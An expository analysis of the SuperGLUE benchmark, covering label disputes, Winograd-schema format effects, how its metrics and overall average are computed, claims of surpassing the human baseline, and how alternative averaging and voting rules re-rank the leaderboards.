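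Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues left text generation out of SuperGLUE because the usual automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, often don't match human judgements of quality. Leaving it out makes the scores easier to trust, but a model that writes badly can still do well on the benchmark. Declerck and colleagues argue that, more broadly, automatic scoring excludes whole areas of competent language use.

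They also found labels that look wrong. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key has "yes" for whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. WiC's creators assumed that people could easily tell the senses apart. Declerck and colleagues asked 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen whether "line" has the same sense in "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" and "A dedicated line". Eleven said yes, as in the answer key, and 14 said no. Disagreement about the labels therefore accounts for part of the gap between the human score of 80 on WiC and a perfect score. A model can use 6,000 training examples to learn the habits of the people who wrote the labels, while the human testers got no sense definitions.

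SuperGLUE also includes two diagnostic sets that don't count toward the average score. One is GLUE's hand-written set, with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one label. The other, Winogender, tests for gender bias using pairs of examples that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Models are scored on accuracy and on gender parity, the share of pairs that the model answers the same way. BERT had a parity score of 97.8 but an accuracy of only 51.7, about the level of guessing. A model that always gives the same answer has perfect parity, so the parity score means little without the accuracy.

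### Winograd schemas as a binary task

Researchers proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test because answering correctly seems to require common sense. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) traces its later versions. GLUE's version, WNLI, used sentence pairs. In SuperGLUE's version, WSC, the model reads one sentence with a pronoun and a noun marked and decides whether the pronoun refers to the noun. In "The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large," the answer is yes if "the trophy" is marked and no if "the suitcase" is marked. No sentence appears in more than one of WSC's training, validation and test sets, which removed the overlap that had pushed models below chance on WNLI's development set.

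However, the model still judges one candidate at a time, and always answering "no" scores 65.1, slightly more than the 64.3 BERT scored at launch. Humans scored 100. RoBERTa later reached 89 on the leaderboard, but its team had changed the format as well as the model. They hid the pronoun, used a program to extract the candidate nouns from the sentence, and had the model choose the one that best fitted the gap. SuperGLUE's rules forbid systems from sharing information between test examples, but this method takes its candidates from a single sentence.

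Liu and colleagues compared six set-ups that lead step by step from RoBERTa's method to the one in SuperGLUE's baseline. For each set-up, they trained the model 60 times with randomly chosen training settings. The test accuracy below comes from combining the five best RoBERTa models, and the spread is the standard deviation of validation accuracy over the 60 runs.

| What the model receives | How it trains | How it answers | Test accuracy | Spread |
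|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence with the pronoun hidden | compares candidates, using the word predictor from pre-training | picks the best candidate | 86 | 2 |
| sentence with a candidate in place of the pronoun | compares candidates, using a new output layer | picks the best candidate | 77 | 7 |
| same | sees all candidates but scores each separately | picks the best candidate | 77 | 8 |
| same | sees only the marked candidate | picks the best candidate | 86 | 6 |
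| same | sees only the marked candidate | yes or no for the marked candidate | 67 | 5 |
| original sentence with the pronoun and noun marked | sees only the marked candidate | yes or no for the marked candidate | 80 | 4 |

The fourth and fifth set-ups train in the same way and differ only in how the model answers, but their test scores are 19 points apart. Because the test set is small, Liu and colleagues use the validation results to estimate a gain of 2 to 6 points. The fourth set-up did not produce this gain on WinoGrande, a larger set of similar problems. Reusing the word predictor that RoBERTa had learned before training on the task gave the steadiest results.

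Switching from the baseline's format to RoBERTa's raised validation accuracy by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 points for BERT. The leaderboard score had risen by 25 points, so the format may account for two-fifths to more than four-fifths of the rise, depending on the model used for the comparison. This estimate is rough because it compares validation results with a test result. The model also mattered, since RoBERTa beat BERT when both used the same format. Liu and colleagues advise benchmark builders either to supply the candidates with the data or to forbid their use. They saw no obvious sign of a similar effect on other tasks.

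Even a high WSC score in a fixed format would leave open whether the schemas themselves were sound. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that schemas are hard to check, although their answers are easy to mark. For example, a schema should not be solvable just by counting which words often occur together, but the result of that count depends on the texts used.

### The same tasks as prompts

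Later researchers gave the tasks to generative models as prompts, without fine-tuning. Each prompt presents an example as plain text that stops where the answer should begin. For WiC, the prompt could contain the two sentences and the question whether "pitch" has the same sense in both. The model then continues the text, or the researcher compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, each prompt also contained 32 solved examples. GPT-3 scored 80.1 on WSC and 75.6 on CB, but 49.4 on WiC, where guessing earns 50. The GPT-3 researchers suspected a general weakness in comparing two sentences, although a poorly chosen prompt could have the same effect. GPT-3 scored 88.6 on the original Winograd problems, but these use different sentences from WSC, so the 8.5-point difference can't be attributed to format alone.

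*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) describes a method between prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. The method rewrites each SuperGLUE task as a text with a gap and trains smaller models to fill it, using 32 labelled examples per task and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. COPA, WSC and ReCoRD need several gaps.

*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tests DeBERTa, Microsoft's successor to BERT, with GPT-3's prompts. On average, DeBERTa scores more than 20 points higher when fine-tuned than when prompted, and the prompted model does only slightly better than a fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning uses the full training data and prompting only a few examples, so the difference does not come from format alone. Still, a SuperGLUE score is of little use without knowing how the model was tested. A prompted score measures how well a model follows a task from a description and a few examples,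 while a fine-tuned score measures how well it can learn the task.

### Claims of general understanding

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no such collection of tasks can support a claim of general language understanding. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world but has arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots. Their objection concerns construct validity, which is how well a test represents the ability it is supposed to measure. If GLUE and SuperGLUE measured language understanding in general, the builders should have derived the tasks from a theory of the skills involved. Instead, they chose from what colleagues proposed and filtered the proposals by licence, format and headroom. (Raji and colleagues attribute the 30 proposals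 to GLUE, but they belong to SuperGLUE.)

Critics point to missing skills, such as handling negation correctly and pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. SuperGLUE does test negation in its diagnostic set, but that set does not count towards the overall score. Critics also object that the suites mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. A person who knows English grammar can use it on any text, whereas knowledge of the world is unlimited, so success on questions about one set of topics is weaker evidence of success on others. All the text is in English, and a text-only test leaves out the physical and social setting in which people use language. A high score can show that a model does well across the included tasks, but not that it understands language in a sense that linguists would recognise.

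The overall score also depends on which tasks are in the suite. *The Benchmark Lottery* recalculated the averages of 55 models for every possible choice of four of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The 70 combinations produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. Many of the models were variants of one design, so some of the reshuffling probably comes from small score differences. Even so, the order at the top could have changed if the call for proposals had turned out slightly differently.

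Raji and colleagues are mainly concerned with how people present the results of such benchmarks, and do not deny that the benchmarks are useful. Microsoft, for example, said that DeBERTa's result on SuperGLUE "marks an important milestone toward general AI". Shavrina and Malykh list DeBERTa's score as 90.3 and the human score as 89.8. Raji and colleagues recommend tests of narrow, well-defined tasks, along with other methods such as error analysis and hand-built tests for particular weaknesses, rather than trying to fix general benchmarks by adding tasks.

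Benchmark builders argue that a shared score helps research. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues point to the many new methods researchers developed while working on GLUE. Bowman and Dahl call benchmarking in language understanding "broken" and consider all eight SuperGLUE tasks saturated, meaning that top models score too high for the tasks to separate them. But they want to repair such benchmarks, because without a trusted measure newcomers struggle to contribute and specialists can pick whatever test makes their system look good. They accept that nobody can prove that a dataset faithfully measures an abstract skill, so they propose making the link between the two as strong as possible for a specific task, language variety and topic. That position is closer to Raji and colleagues' than the word "general" in GLUE's name suggests.

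Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against using the failures of old models to describe new ones. BERT did slightly worse than chance on WSC, while DeBERTa reached 96%, yet many studies of what language models cannot do still examined only BERT. He also argues that if meaning requires a connection to the world outside language, a model trained only on text may lack it by definition, but this does not let us predict how well the model will do on text tasks.

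The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Raji and colleagues are right that eight tasks chosen for BERT's weaknesses are not a sample of language use, so an average over them cannot represent language use as a whole. But the suite can still show that one system handles these eight tasks better than another, which is most of what researchers use it for. That use still requires good data, and Bowman and Dahl set four conditions: a benchmark should test the full range of the skill, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect real differences, and discourage harmful bias.

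Some of SuperGLUE's test sets are too small to measure small improvements reliably. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand examples, and one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, but CB has 250 test examples and WSC has 146. SuperGLUE also requires everyone who submits a system to run Winogender, a test of gender bias, but most papers omit the result. One remedy Bowman and Dahl suggest is to give researchers only a combined score that includes the bias results, so that they cannot leave them out.

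## SuperGLUE: macro F1, per-answer F1 and the overall average

SuperGLUE scores five of its eight tasks by accuracy alone. For BoolQ, COPA and WiC, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues kept the metric of the paper that introduced the data. CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD each have two metrics, and the task score is their unweighted average. The table compares people with two baselines. The first gives the same answer to every item, except on ReCoRD, where it picks the name that overlaps most with the other candidate names. The second, BERT++, is BERT with an extra round of training on a larger related dataset for four tasks. That dataset is MNLI for BoolQ, CB and RTE, and SWAG, a set of commonsense problems, for COPA.

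| Task | Metrics | Same answer every time | BERT++ | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | accuracy | 62.3 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | accuracy / macro F1 | 48.4 / 21.7 | 90.4 / 84.7 | 98.9 / 95.8 |
| COPA | accuracy | 50.0 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| MultiRC | per-answer F1 / exact match | 61.1 / 0.3 | 70.0 / 24.1 | 81.8 / 51.9 |
| ReCoRD | token-level F1 / exact match | 33.4 / 32.5 | 72.0 / 71.3 | 91.7 / 91.3 |
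| RTE | accuracy | 50.3 | 79.0 | 93.6 |
| WiC | accuracy | 50.0 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| WSC | accuracy | 65.1 | 64.3 | 100.0 |
| **Overall** | | **47.1** | **71.5** | **89.8** |

### CommitmentBank: accuracy with macro F1

CB has three labels, and few of its examples are neutral. The most common label covers 48.4% of the test set, so a model that always predicts it has an accuracy of 48.4. Its precision on that class is 48.4% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 48.4 × 100 / 148.4 = 65.2. The other two labels have an F1 of 0 because the model never predicts them. Macro F1 is therefore 65.2 / 3 = 21.7, and the task score, which averages accuracy and macro F1, is about 35.

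Macro F1 also affects models that make few mistakes. Suppose a test has 48 contradictions, 46 entailments and 6 neutral examples, and a model gets everything right except that it calls all six neutral examples contradictions. Its accuracy is 94. Its F1 is 100 on entailment, 94.1 on contradiction and 0 on neutral, so macro F1 is 64.7 and the task score is 79.4. The six mistakes lower accuracy by 6 points and the task score by more than 20.

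The human scores on CB show the same effect. SuperGLUE reports a sample of 100 examples, but an accuracy of 98.9 is impossible on exactly 100. That accuracy and the macro F1 of 95.8 are consistent with a single mistake among about 90 examples, if the mistake involved a neutral class of about five. One wrong answer would then have lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and macro F1 by 4.2 points.

Wang and colleagues added macro F1 for CB because its classes are unbalanced, but not for BoolQ, where the more common answer covers 62.3% of the test set, or for WSC, where it covers 65.1%. According to Hugging Face's *super_glue*, the script that loads the data, the builders gave WSC's validation set a 65% share of "no" answers to match the hidden test set. If both tasks were scored like CB, by averaging accuracy and macro F1, a model that always gives the more common answer would score 50.3 on BoolQ and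 52.3 on WSC.

### MultiRC: per-answer F1 with exact match

A MultiRC question can have several right answers, and the model judges each candidate separately. *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the dataset, defines two F1 scores for this format. Per-answer F1 (F1a) is computed over the pooled candidates of all questions. F1m computes precision and recall for each question, averages each over all questions, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. SuperGLUE uses F1a and adds exact match (EM), which gives credit for a question only when the model judges all of its candidates correctly.

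Suppose a passage reads "Tomas sowed beans on Monday and peas on Wednesday. A frost on Tuesday night killed everything in his garden", and the question is "Which crop could he still harvest?" The candidates are "The peas", "The one he sowed on Wednesday", "The beans", "Both crops" and "Neither". The first two are right. A model selects these two and "Both crops", which the format allows even though its answers contradict each other. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so F1m and F1a are both 80. Exact match is 0.

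The two F1 scores can differ only when there is more than one question. Suppose a second question has four right answers and the model selects just one answer, which is right, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4. Average precision is now 83.3 and average recall is 62.5, so F1m is 71.4. The pooled counts are three true positives, one false positive and three false negatives, so F1a is 60. A question with many right answers has more influence on F1a than a question with one, while F1m gives all questions the same weight.

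Khashabi and colleagues introduced F1a because each answer can be judged independently of the others. F1a depends heavily on how often a model answers "true". Always answering "true" gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of true answers, p, so F1a is 2p / (1 + p). The baseline's score of 61.1 implies that p is about 44%. Other figures from the paper roughly agree. A coin-tossing baseline scored an F1a of 47.6 on the test set, which implies 45%, and the whole dataset averages 2.58 right answers among 5.44 candidates per question, or 47%.

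True answers are therefore in the minority. Always answering "false" would earn an F1a of 0, so the baseline that Wang and colleagues list as "most frequent" must have answered "true", the less frequent label. Their bag-of-words baseline, which averages word vectors and ignores word order, scored an F1a of 0.0 and an exact match of 0.4, so it must have answered "false" almost every time. It would have judged about 56% of the candidate answers correctly, against 44% for always answering "true", yet its F1a is 61 points lower.

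One metric on one task, MultiRC, even changes the overall ranking. The same-answer baseline, which does not use the text, scores 47.1 overall, while the bag-of-words baseline, which uses it crudely, scores 44.3. Without MultiRC, the order reverses, with about 50.8 for the bag of words and 49.4 for the same-answer baseline.

Exact match largely corrects for this, because always answering "true" gets a question right only when every candidate is correct, which happens in 0.3% of questions. BERT++ beats that baseline by only 9 points on F1a but by almost 24 on exact match. Exact match is harsh, though. The test set has about 5.4 candidates per question, so a model that judges 90% of them correctly, with its mistakes spread at random, gets only about 57% of questions entirely right.

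Faulty labels also distort exact match more than F1a. Declerck and colleagues found a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion where the answer key marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. Anyone who treats the two answers alike gets one answer wrong under F1a but loses the whole question under exact match. If 2% of the labels were wrong, again at random, about 10% of the questions would contain at least one of them.

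### ReCoRD: the best match over all mentions

In ReCoRD, the model fills a gap with a name from a news article. The article may refer to the same person in several ways, and SuperGLUE accepts all of them. For each question, the scorer computes token-level F1 between the model's answer and each accepted form and keeps the highest value. An answer counts as an exact match if it matches any accepted form.

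Suppose the right answer is a politician whom the article calls both "Ellen Marsh" and "Marsh", and the article also mentions her brother David. A model that answers "Marsh" gets full marks on both exact match and F1. A model that answers "David Marsh" gets 0 on exact match. Its F1 is 50 against "Ellen Marsh", where precision and recall are both 1/2, and 66.7 against "Marsh", where precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. The scorer keeps the higher F1, so the model gets 66.7 for naming the wrong person.

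Such cases must be rare, or at least rarely change the result, because the two metrics differ by at most a point for every system in the table. Unlike the two MultiRC metrics, they measure nearly the same thing here, so SuperGLUE could drop one of them without a visible effect on the overall score.

### Recomputing the overall score

For BERT++, the three tasks with two metrics have the following scores:

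- CB: (90.4 + 84.7) / 2 = 87.55
- MultiRC: (70.0 + 24.1) / 2 = 47.05
- ReCoRD: (72.0 + 71.3) / 2 = 71.65

With the tasks in the table's order, the overall score is (79.0 + 87.55 + 73.8 + 47.05 + 71.65 + 79.0 + 69.5 + 64.3) / 8 = 71.5. The same calculation gives 89.8 for the human estimate, using 97.35 on CB, 66.85 on MultiRC and 91.5 on ReCoRD.

MultiRC is the lowest task score for both BERT++ and the human estimate, mainly because of exact match. If SuperGLUE scored MultiRC by F1a alone, BERT++'s overall score would rise to about 74.4 and the human estimate to about 91.7. By exact match alone, they would fall to 68.6 and 87.9. The choice of metric therefore changes the overall score for the same answers by 5.7 points for BERT++ and 3.7 for the human estimate. The gap between them changes less, from 17.3 points with F1a to 19.3 with exact match. Changing the metric thus affects overall scores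 much more than the gap between a weak system and a strong one, but it can change which of two strong systems ranks higher.

### What one test item is worth

SuperGLUE weights its eight tasks equally, so an item in a small task affects the overall score more than an item in a large one. Each of the 146 WSC items is worth 100 / 146 / 8 = 0.086 points, about as much as 68 of the 10,000 ReCoRD questions, which are worth about 0.001 points each. An RTE item is worth about 0.042 points, a COPA item 0.025, a WiC item 0.009 and a BoolQ item about 0.004. A CB item has no fixed value because its effect on macro F1 depends on its class.

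A few test items can settle the order at the top of the leaderboard. On 8 October 2022, Vega v2 led with an overall score of 91.3, and ST-MoE-32B was second with 91.2. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes how Vega v2 was built. Vega v2 scored 98.6 on WSC and ST-MoE-32B scored 96.6, a difference of three sentences. Those three sentences add about 0.26 points to the overall score, about twice Vega v2's unrounded lead of about 0.12.

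Vega v2 led on CB, COPA, RTE and WSC, which include the three tasks with the fewest test items. ST-MoE-32B was ahead on the other four tasks. Because those three tasks also have the least training data, Zhong and colleagues used a technique for them that transfers what the model learned on a related task. This fits SuperGLUE's stated aim of encouraging progress on learning from little data, but it also let gains on a small number of test items raise the overall score substantially.

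Teams can also benefit from luck by submitting repeatedly. SuperGLUE allows only two submissions a day and six a month, to limit overfitting to the private test labels. But when one sentence can change the score by almost 0.1 points, a few attempts may be enough to move up a place on the leaderboard.

### Testing the equal weights

Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they lacked a fair criterion for weighting them differently. One way to test this reason is to try other defensible criteria. The first alternative below weights each task by its number of test items, counting MultiRC by questions. The second groups the tasks by skill and gives a quarter of the weight to each of question answering (BoolQ, COPA, MultiRC and ReCoRD), entailment (CB and RTE), word sense (WiC) and coreference (WSC). The T5 and DeBERTa scores come from the leaderboard as reproduced in *DeBERTa*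 (2020), the paper on Microsoft's model. The DeBERTa scores are for a single model, not an ensemble.

| Rule | BERT++ | T5 | DeBERTa | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (official) | 71.5 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| Weighted by number of test items | 71.8 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 88.8 |
| Equal weight for each skill | 71.2 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 90.6 |
| Equal weights, MultiRC by F1a alone | 74.4 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 91.7 |

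Weighting by items counts every answer equally, so ReCoRD supplies 49% of the score and WSC less than 1%, only because it is easier to make questions from news articles than to write Winograd schemas. Weighting by skill avoids this, but the builder has to decide what counts as one skill. COPA, for example, tests causal knowledge as much as question answering.

DeBERTa leads people by 2.0 points when tasks are weighted by items but trails them by 1.5 when they are weighted by skills. Wang and colleagues were therefore right that no criterion stands out as the fair one, and equal weights are a reasonable default. Equal weighting is still a choice, though, and its result falls between the other two. The choice hardly matters for BERT++, which trails people by at least 17 points and whose score varies by only 0.6 points across the three weightings. But it can change any conclusion that depends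 on a lead of about a point.

### How the human estimate came about

SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 combines results from several papers, and no single group of people completed the whole benchmark. The papers' procedures differ in pay, voting and other ways.

On MultiRC, four native speakers answered a part of the test set. Khashabi and colleagues report four human scores from this exercise: F1m of 86.4 and F1a of 83.8 on the development set, and F1m of 84.3 and F1a of 81.8 on the test set. SuperGLUE uses the last, which is the right one for its rule but also the lowest. (Declerck and colleagues write that the four people labelled 166 test instances. These must be paragraphs, since the test set has 9,693 candidate answers.)

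On ReCoRD, 2,257 crowdworkers took part. On WiC, four people answered 100 items each, with some overlap, and scored between 79 and 82. For CB, the builders asked workers to choose among seven options, then merged these into the three labels. The workers had practised on examples that the original annotators disagreed about, which are harder than the test examples. On WSC, the builders had workers answer all 146 test items, and the majority vote was right on every one.

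Most of these samples are small. People answered 89 of 100 BoolQ questions correctly, a score with a standard error of about 3 points, or 0.4 points of the overall score. Including the sampling error from WiC (300 items) and RTE (500 items) raises the standard error of the overall human estimate to about 0.5 points, before counting the other tasks. The perfect human score on COPA also comes from only 100 items. If the true score were 97, a sample of that size would still come out perfect about one time in twenty.

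Declerck and colleagues suspect that low or unreported pay contributed to the weak human results on ReCoRD and MultiRC. Sampling error can raise or lower an estimate of human performance, but poor pay would only lower it.

### Passing 89.8

Microsoft's single DeBERTa model reached 89.9 by 29 December 2020, about a year and a half after SuperGLUE appeared. Microsoft called this the first time a model had surpassed human performance on the suite. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, writes instead that Google's T5 + Meena did so first, with 90.2 on 5 January 2021. The accounts differ because they refer to different DeBERTa systems. The single model came before Google's result, and an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, passed Google's score a day later with 90.3.

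The lead of the single model is made up as follows, with each task's metrics averaged:

| Task | Human estimate | DeBERTa, single model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB | 97.4 | 96.1 | −1.3 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 96.8 | −3.2 |
| MultiRC | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 76.4 | −3.6 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |

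People scored higher than DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks, but the eight differences add up to 0.7 points in DeBERTa's favor. Dividing by eight gives DeBERTa an overall lead of 0.09 points. That is almost exactly the value of one WSC item, so one more wrong answer on that task would have put DeBERTa about level with people. The lead is also only about a fifth of the standard error of the human estimate.

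DeBERTa's lead over people comes from MultiRC. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 91.9. Much of the MultiRC advantage comes from exact match, where DeBERTa scored 63.7 and people 51.9. If MultiRC were scored with F1a alone, the single DeBERTa model would have stayed behind people, at 91.4 against 91.7. T5 + Meena and the DeBERTa ensemble would both have passed them in the first week of January 2021, with about 91.8. Changing the metric therefore changes which system was first, but moves the date by only a week. Weighting matters more, because with equal weight for each skill, those two systems would still have trailed people by about a point. Of the top five models on the October 2022 leaderboard, only Vega v2 would have been ahead of people, with 90.8 against 90.6.

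*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that beating the human average does not mean beating people on every task. Microsoft also wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration. SuperGLUE does not test this ability in fine-tuned models, because they train on each task first. The score supports the more modest claim that by early 2021 the best fine-tuned models were about as good as briefly trained crowdworkers on these eight datasets taken together.

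### After saturation

By October 2022, the five best models scored between 90.4 and 91.3, and their sizes had little to do with their ranking. Vega v2, with 6 billion parameters, ranked above PaLM, which was fifth with 540 billion. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues found that the human estimate had dropped to eighth place on the leaderboard.

Little of the remaining gap to 100 is useful for ranking models. Vega v2 was 8.7 points short, and MultiRC and WiC accounted for 5.9 of those points. All five leading models scored between 77.1 and 77.7 on WiC, below the human score of 80. The labels in both MultiRC and WiC are open to dispute, so a model that gained much on either might have learned more of the annotators' habits without understanding the sentences any better. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* quotes a researcher who, just after DeBERTa's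 result, saw no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin.

Zhong and colleagues probably submitted the same answer for every example when they ran Vega v2 on the two diagnostic sets, which don't count towards the score. Vega v2's Matthews correlation on the hand-written entailment set was −0.4 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), while the other four leaders scored between 67.8 and 72.9. Its gender parity on Winogender was a perfect 100. The bag-of-words baseline has the same two figures. Declerck and colleagues report that the best models beat people on six of ten SuperGLUE tasks, but their ten include the diagnostic sets, and Vega v2's parity score is one of the six. Models led on five of the eight tasks that count.

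Although the best models already score near the top of the scale, SuperGLUE is still useful for comparing training methods on smaller models. *HyperMoE* (2024) uses the SuperGLUE and GLUE tasks to compare ways of fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model, a network that sends each input to only some of its parts. It follows the official rule and takes the plain average of eight task scores. Two of the methods average 64.04 and 64.21, both below BERT++, so the results are not evidence about the state of the art. Answering two more WSC sentences correctly on the official test set would raise the average by about as much as the 0.17-point difference between them.

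## The GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards ranked again by other rules

GLUE and SuperGLUE rank models by the arithmetic mean of their task scores, and another rule can rank the same models differently. Suppose model A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three tasks, and model B scores 68 on each. The last column of the table shows the third score A would need to tie with B.

| Rule | A | B | Winner | Third score A needs |
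|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 68 | A | 24 |
| Majority of tasks | 2 tasks | 1 task | A | none |
| Geometric mean | 62.4 | 68 | B | 38.8 |
| Harmonic mean | 54 | 68 | B | 45.7 |

The rules differ in how heavily they penalize A's low score on the third task. With the arithmetic mean, A's two 22-point leads outweigh its 38-point deficit. The geometric mean compares proportions, so raising a score from 30 to 33 helps as much as raising one from 90 to 99, and a low score is hard to offset. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more. Ranking by who wins the most tasks ignores the size of the deficit, so A would win even with a score of 0 on the third task. Someone who needs a system for all three tasks has reason to prefer the geometric or harmonic mean, while someone who will mostly use the first two has reason to prefer counting wins.

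### Geometric and harmonic means

Shavrina and Malykh recalculated the May 2021 leaderboards using the geometric and harmonic means. With either mean, the human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. They concluded that models had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE.

Their own figures suggest a different explanation, which is that the new means include two diagnostic sets that the official eight-task SuperGLUE average leaves out. People do much better than models on both. On the hand-written entailment set, DeBERTa scored 66.7 and people scored 76.6. On Winogender, which tests for gender bias, DeBERTa averaged 93.6 and people averaged 99.5. The table shows all three means recomputed with and without these sets, using the DeBERTa ensemble that led the leaderboard at the time.

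| Mean | Humans, 8 tasks | DeBERTa, 8 tasks | Humans, with diagnostic sets | DeBERTa, with diagnostic sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.8 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| Harmonic | 88.3 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 86.9 |

With the diagnostic sets included, people come first on every mean. Without them, DeBERTa comes first on every mean, by 0.5, 0.8 or 1.2 points depending on the mean. The order therefore depends on the choice of tasks, not the choice of mean. The diagnostic sets also account for the one swap between models that Shavrina and Malykh report on SuperGLUE, in which PAI-ALBERT overtakes Nezha-Plus. Nezha-Plus is ahead or level on seven of the eight scored tasks but did far worse on the diagnostic sets.

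The GLUE result has a similar flaw. The human geometric mean of 86.9 covers ten scores, because the two MNLI test sections count separately. DeBERTa's geometric mean over the same ten is about 90.5. Its reported mean of 86.3 is possible only with an eleventh score of about 53, which must be the one on GLUE's diagnostic set. The human row has no diagnostic score, so including that set lowered only the models' means.

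DeBERTa's lead over the human baseline on SuperGLUE grows under the stricter means because the human scores are more uneven. Like model A in the example above, the human baseline has a low score, on MultiRC, but beats DeBERTa on most tasks.

Shavrina and Malykh also tried two multilingual suites, XTREME and XGLUE, and the order stayed the same on both. On XTREME, people scored 12 points higher than the best model, so no reasonable way of averaging could have reversed the order. On XGLUE, they compared only two models.

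### Voting rules

A different approach keeps only the order of the models on each task. It comes from social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Each task acts as a voter that ranks the models, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Rofin and colleagues built a toolkit of eight such rules, and these five matter most here:

- Plurality: a model gets a point for every task on which it comes first.
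- Borda: on each task, a model gets a point for every model ranked below it. With 22 models, first place earns 21 points and last place earns 0.
- Dowdall: first place earns 1 point, second place 1/2, third place 1/3, and so on.
- Copeland: every pair of models meets head to head, and the one that ranks higher on more tasks wins. A model's score is its wins minus its losses.
- Minimax: this rule looks at a model's worst head-to-head defeat and counts the tasks on which the victor was ahead. The smaller this number, the better, and an undefeated model scores 0.

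Rofin and colleagues illustrate the rules with four models, A to D, on five tasks:

| Task | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | C | D | B |
| 3 | B | D | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | D | A |
| 5 | D | B | C | A |

The rules give these scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Borda | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Dowdall | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.42 |
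| Copeland | −3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Minimax | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Model A wins under plurality, although it comes last on three tasks and loses to every other model head to head. B wins under Borda, Copeland and Minimax, and ties with A under Dowdall, which gives extra weight to first places. The toolkit's Threshold rule counts the tasks on which a model is not last, and C wins because it is never last. With only two models, plurality, Borda, Dowdall, Copeland and Minimax all pick the model that wins more tasks, so they would all put A first in the example that opened this section.

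A model that beats every other model head to head, as B does here, is called a Condorcet winner. It always comes first under Copeland and Minimax, but may not under the other three rules. Some leaderboards have no Condorcet winner because two models tie or three models beat one another in a cycle.

Colombo and colleagues prefer the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the task rankings on the fewest pairs of models. In the example it is B, C, D, A. This order disagrees with two of the five tasks on every pair, and no other order has fewer disagreements. Finding the consensus is hard in general because the number of possible orders grows so fast, reaching about 10²¹ for 22 models. Colombo and colleagues therefore approximate it with the Borda count, which gives an order with at most five times as many disagreements as the best one. In the example, both methods give the same order.

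### Results on the two leaderboards

Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 GLUE systems and 22 SuperGLUE systems, including the human baseline. They compared each new ranking with the published one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The model ERNIE led the published SuperGLUE ranking.

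| Rule | τ, GLUE | τ, SuperGLUE | Tied systems, GLUE | Tied systems, SuperGLUE | First on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | ERNIE |
| Borda | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0 | 1 | ERNIE |
| Dowdall | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | humans |
| Copeland | 0.23 | 0.08 | 6 | 2 | humans |
| Plurality | 0.03 | −0.15 | 25 | 17 | humans |
| Minimax | −0.05 | −0.50 | 21 | 17 | humans and ERNIE |

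The published GLUE leader stayed first under all six rules. On SuperGLUE, the human baseline rose from fourth place to first under Copeland, plurality and Dowdall. Under Minimax, it tied for first with ERNIE because neither lost a head-to-head comparison. They must have drawn with each other, so SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner. T5+UDG, a system based on Google's T5, came first under the Threshold rule.

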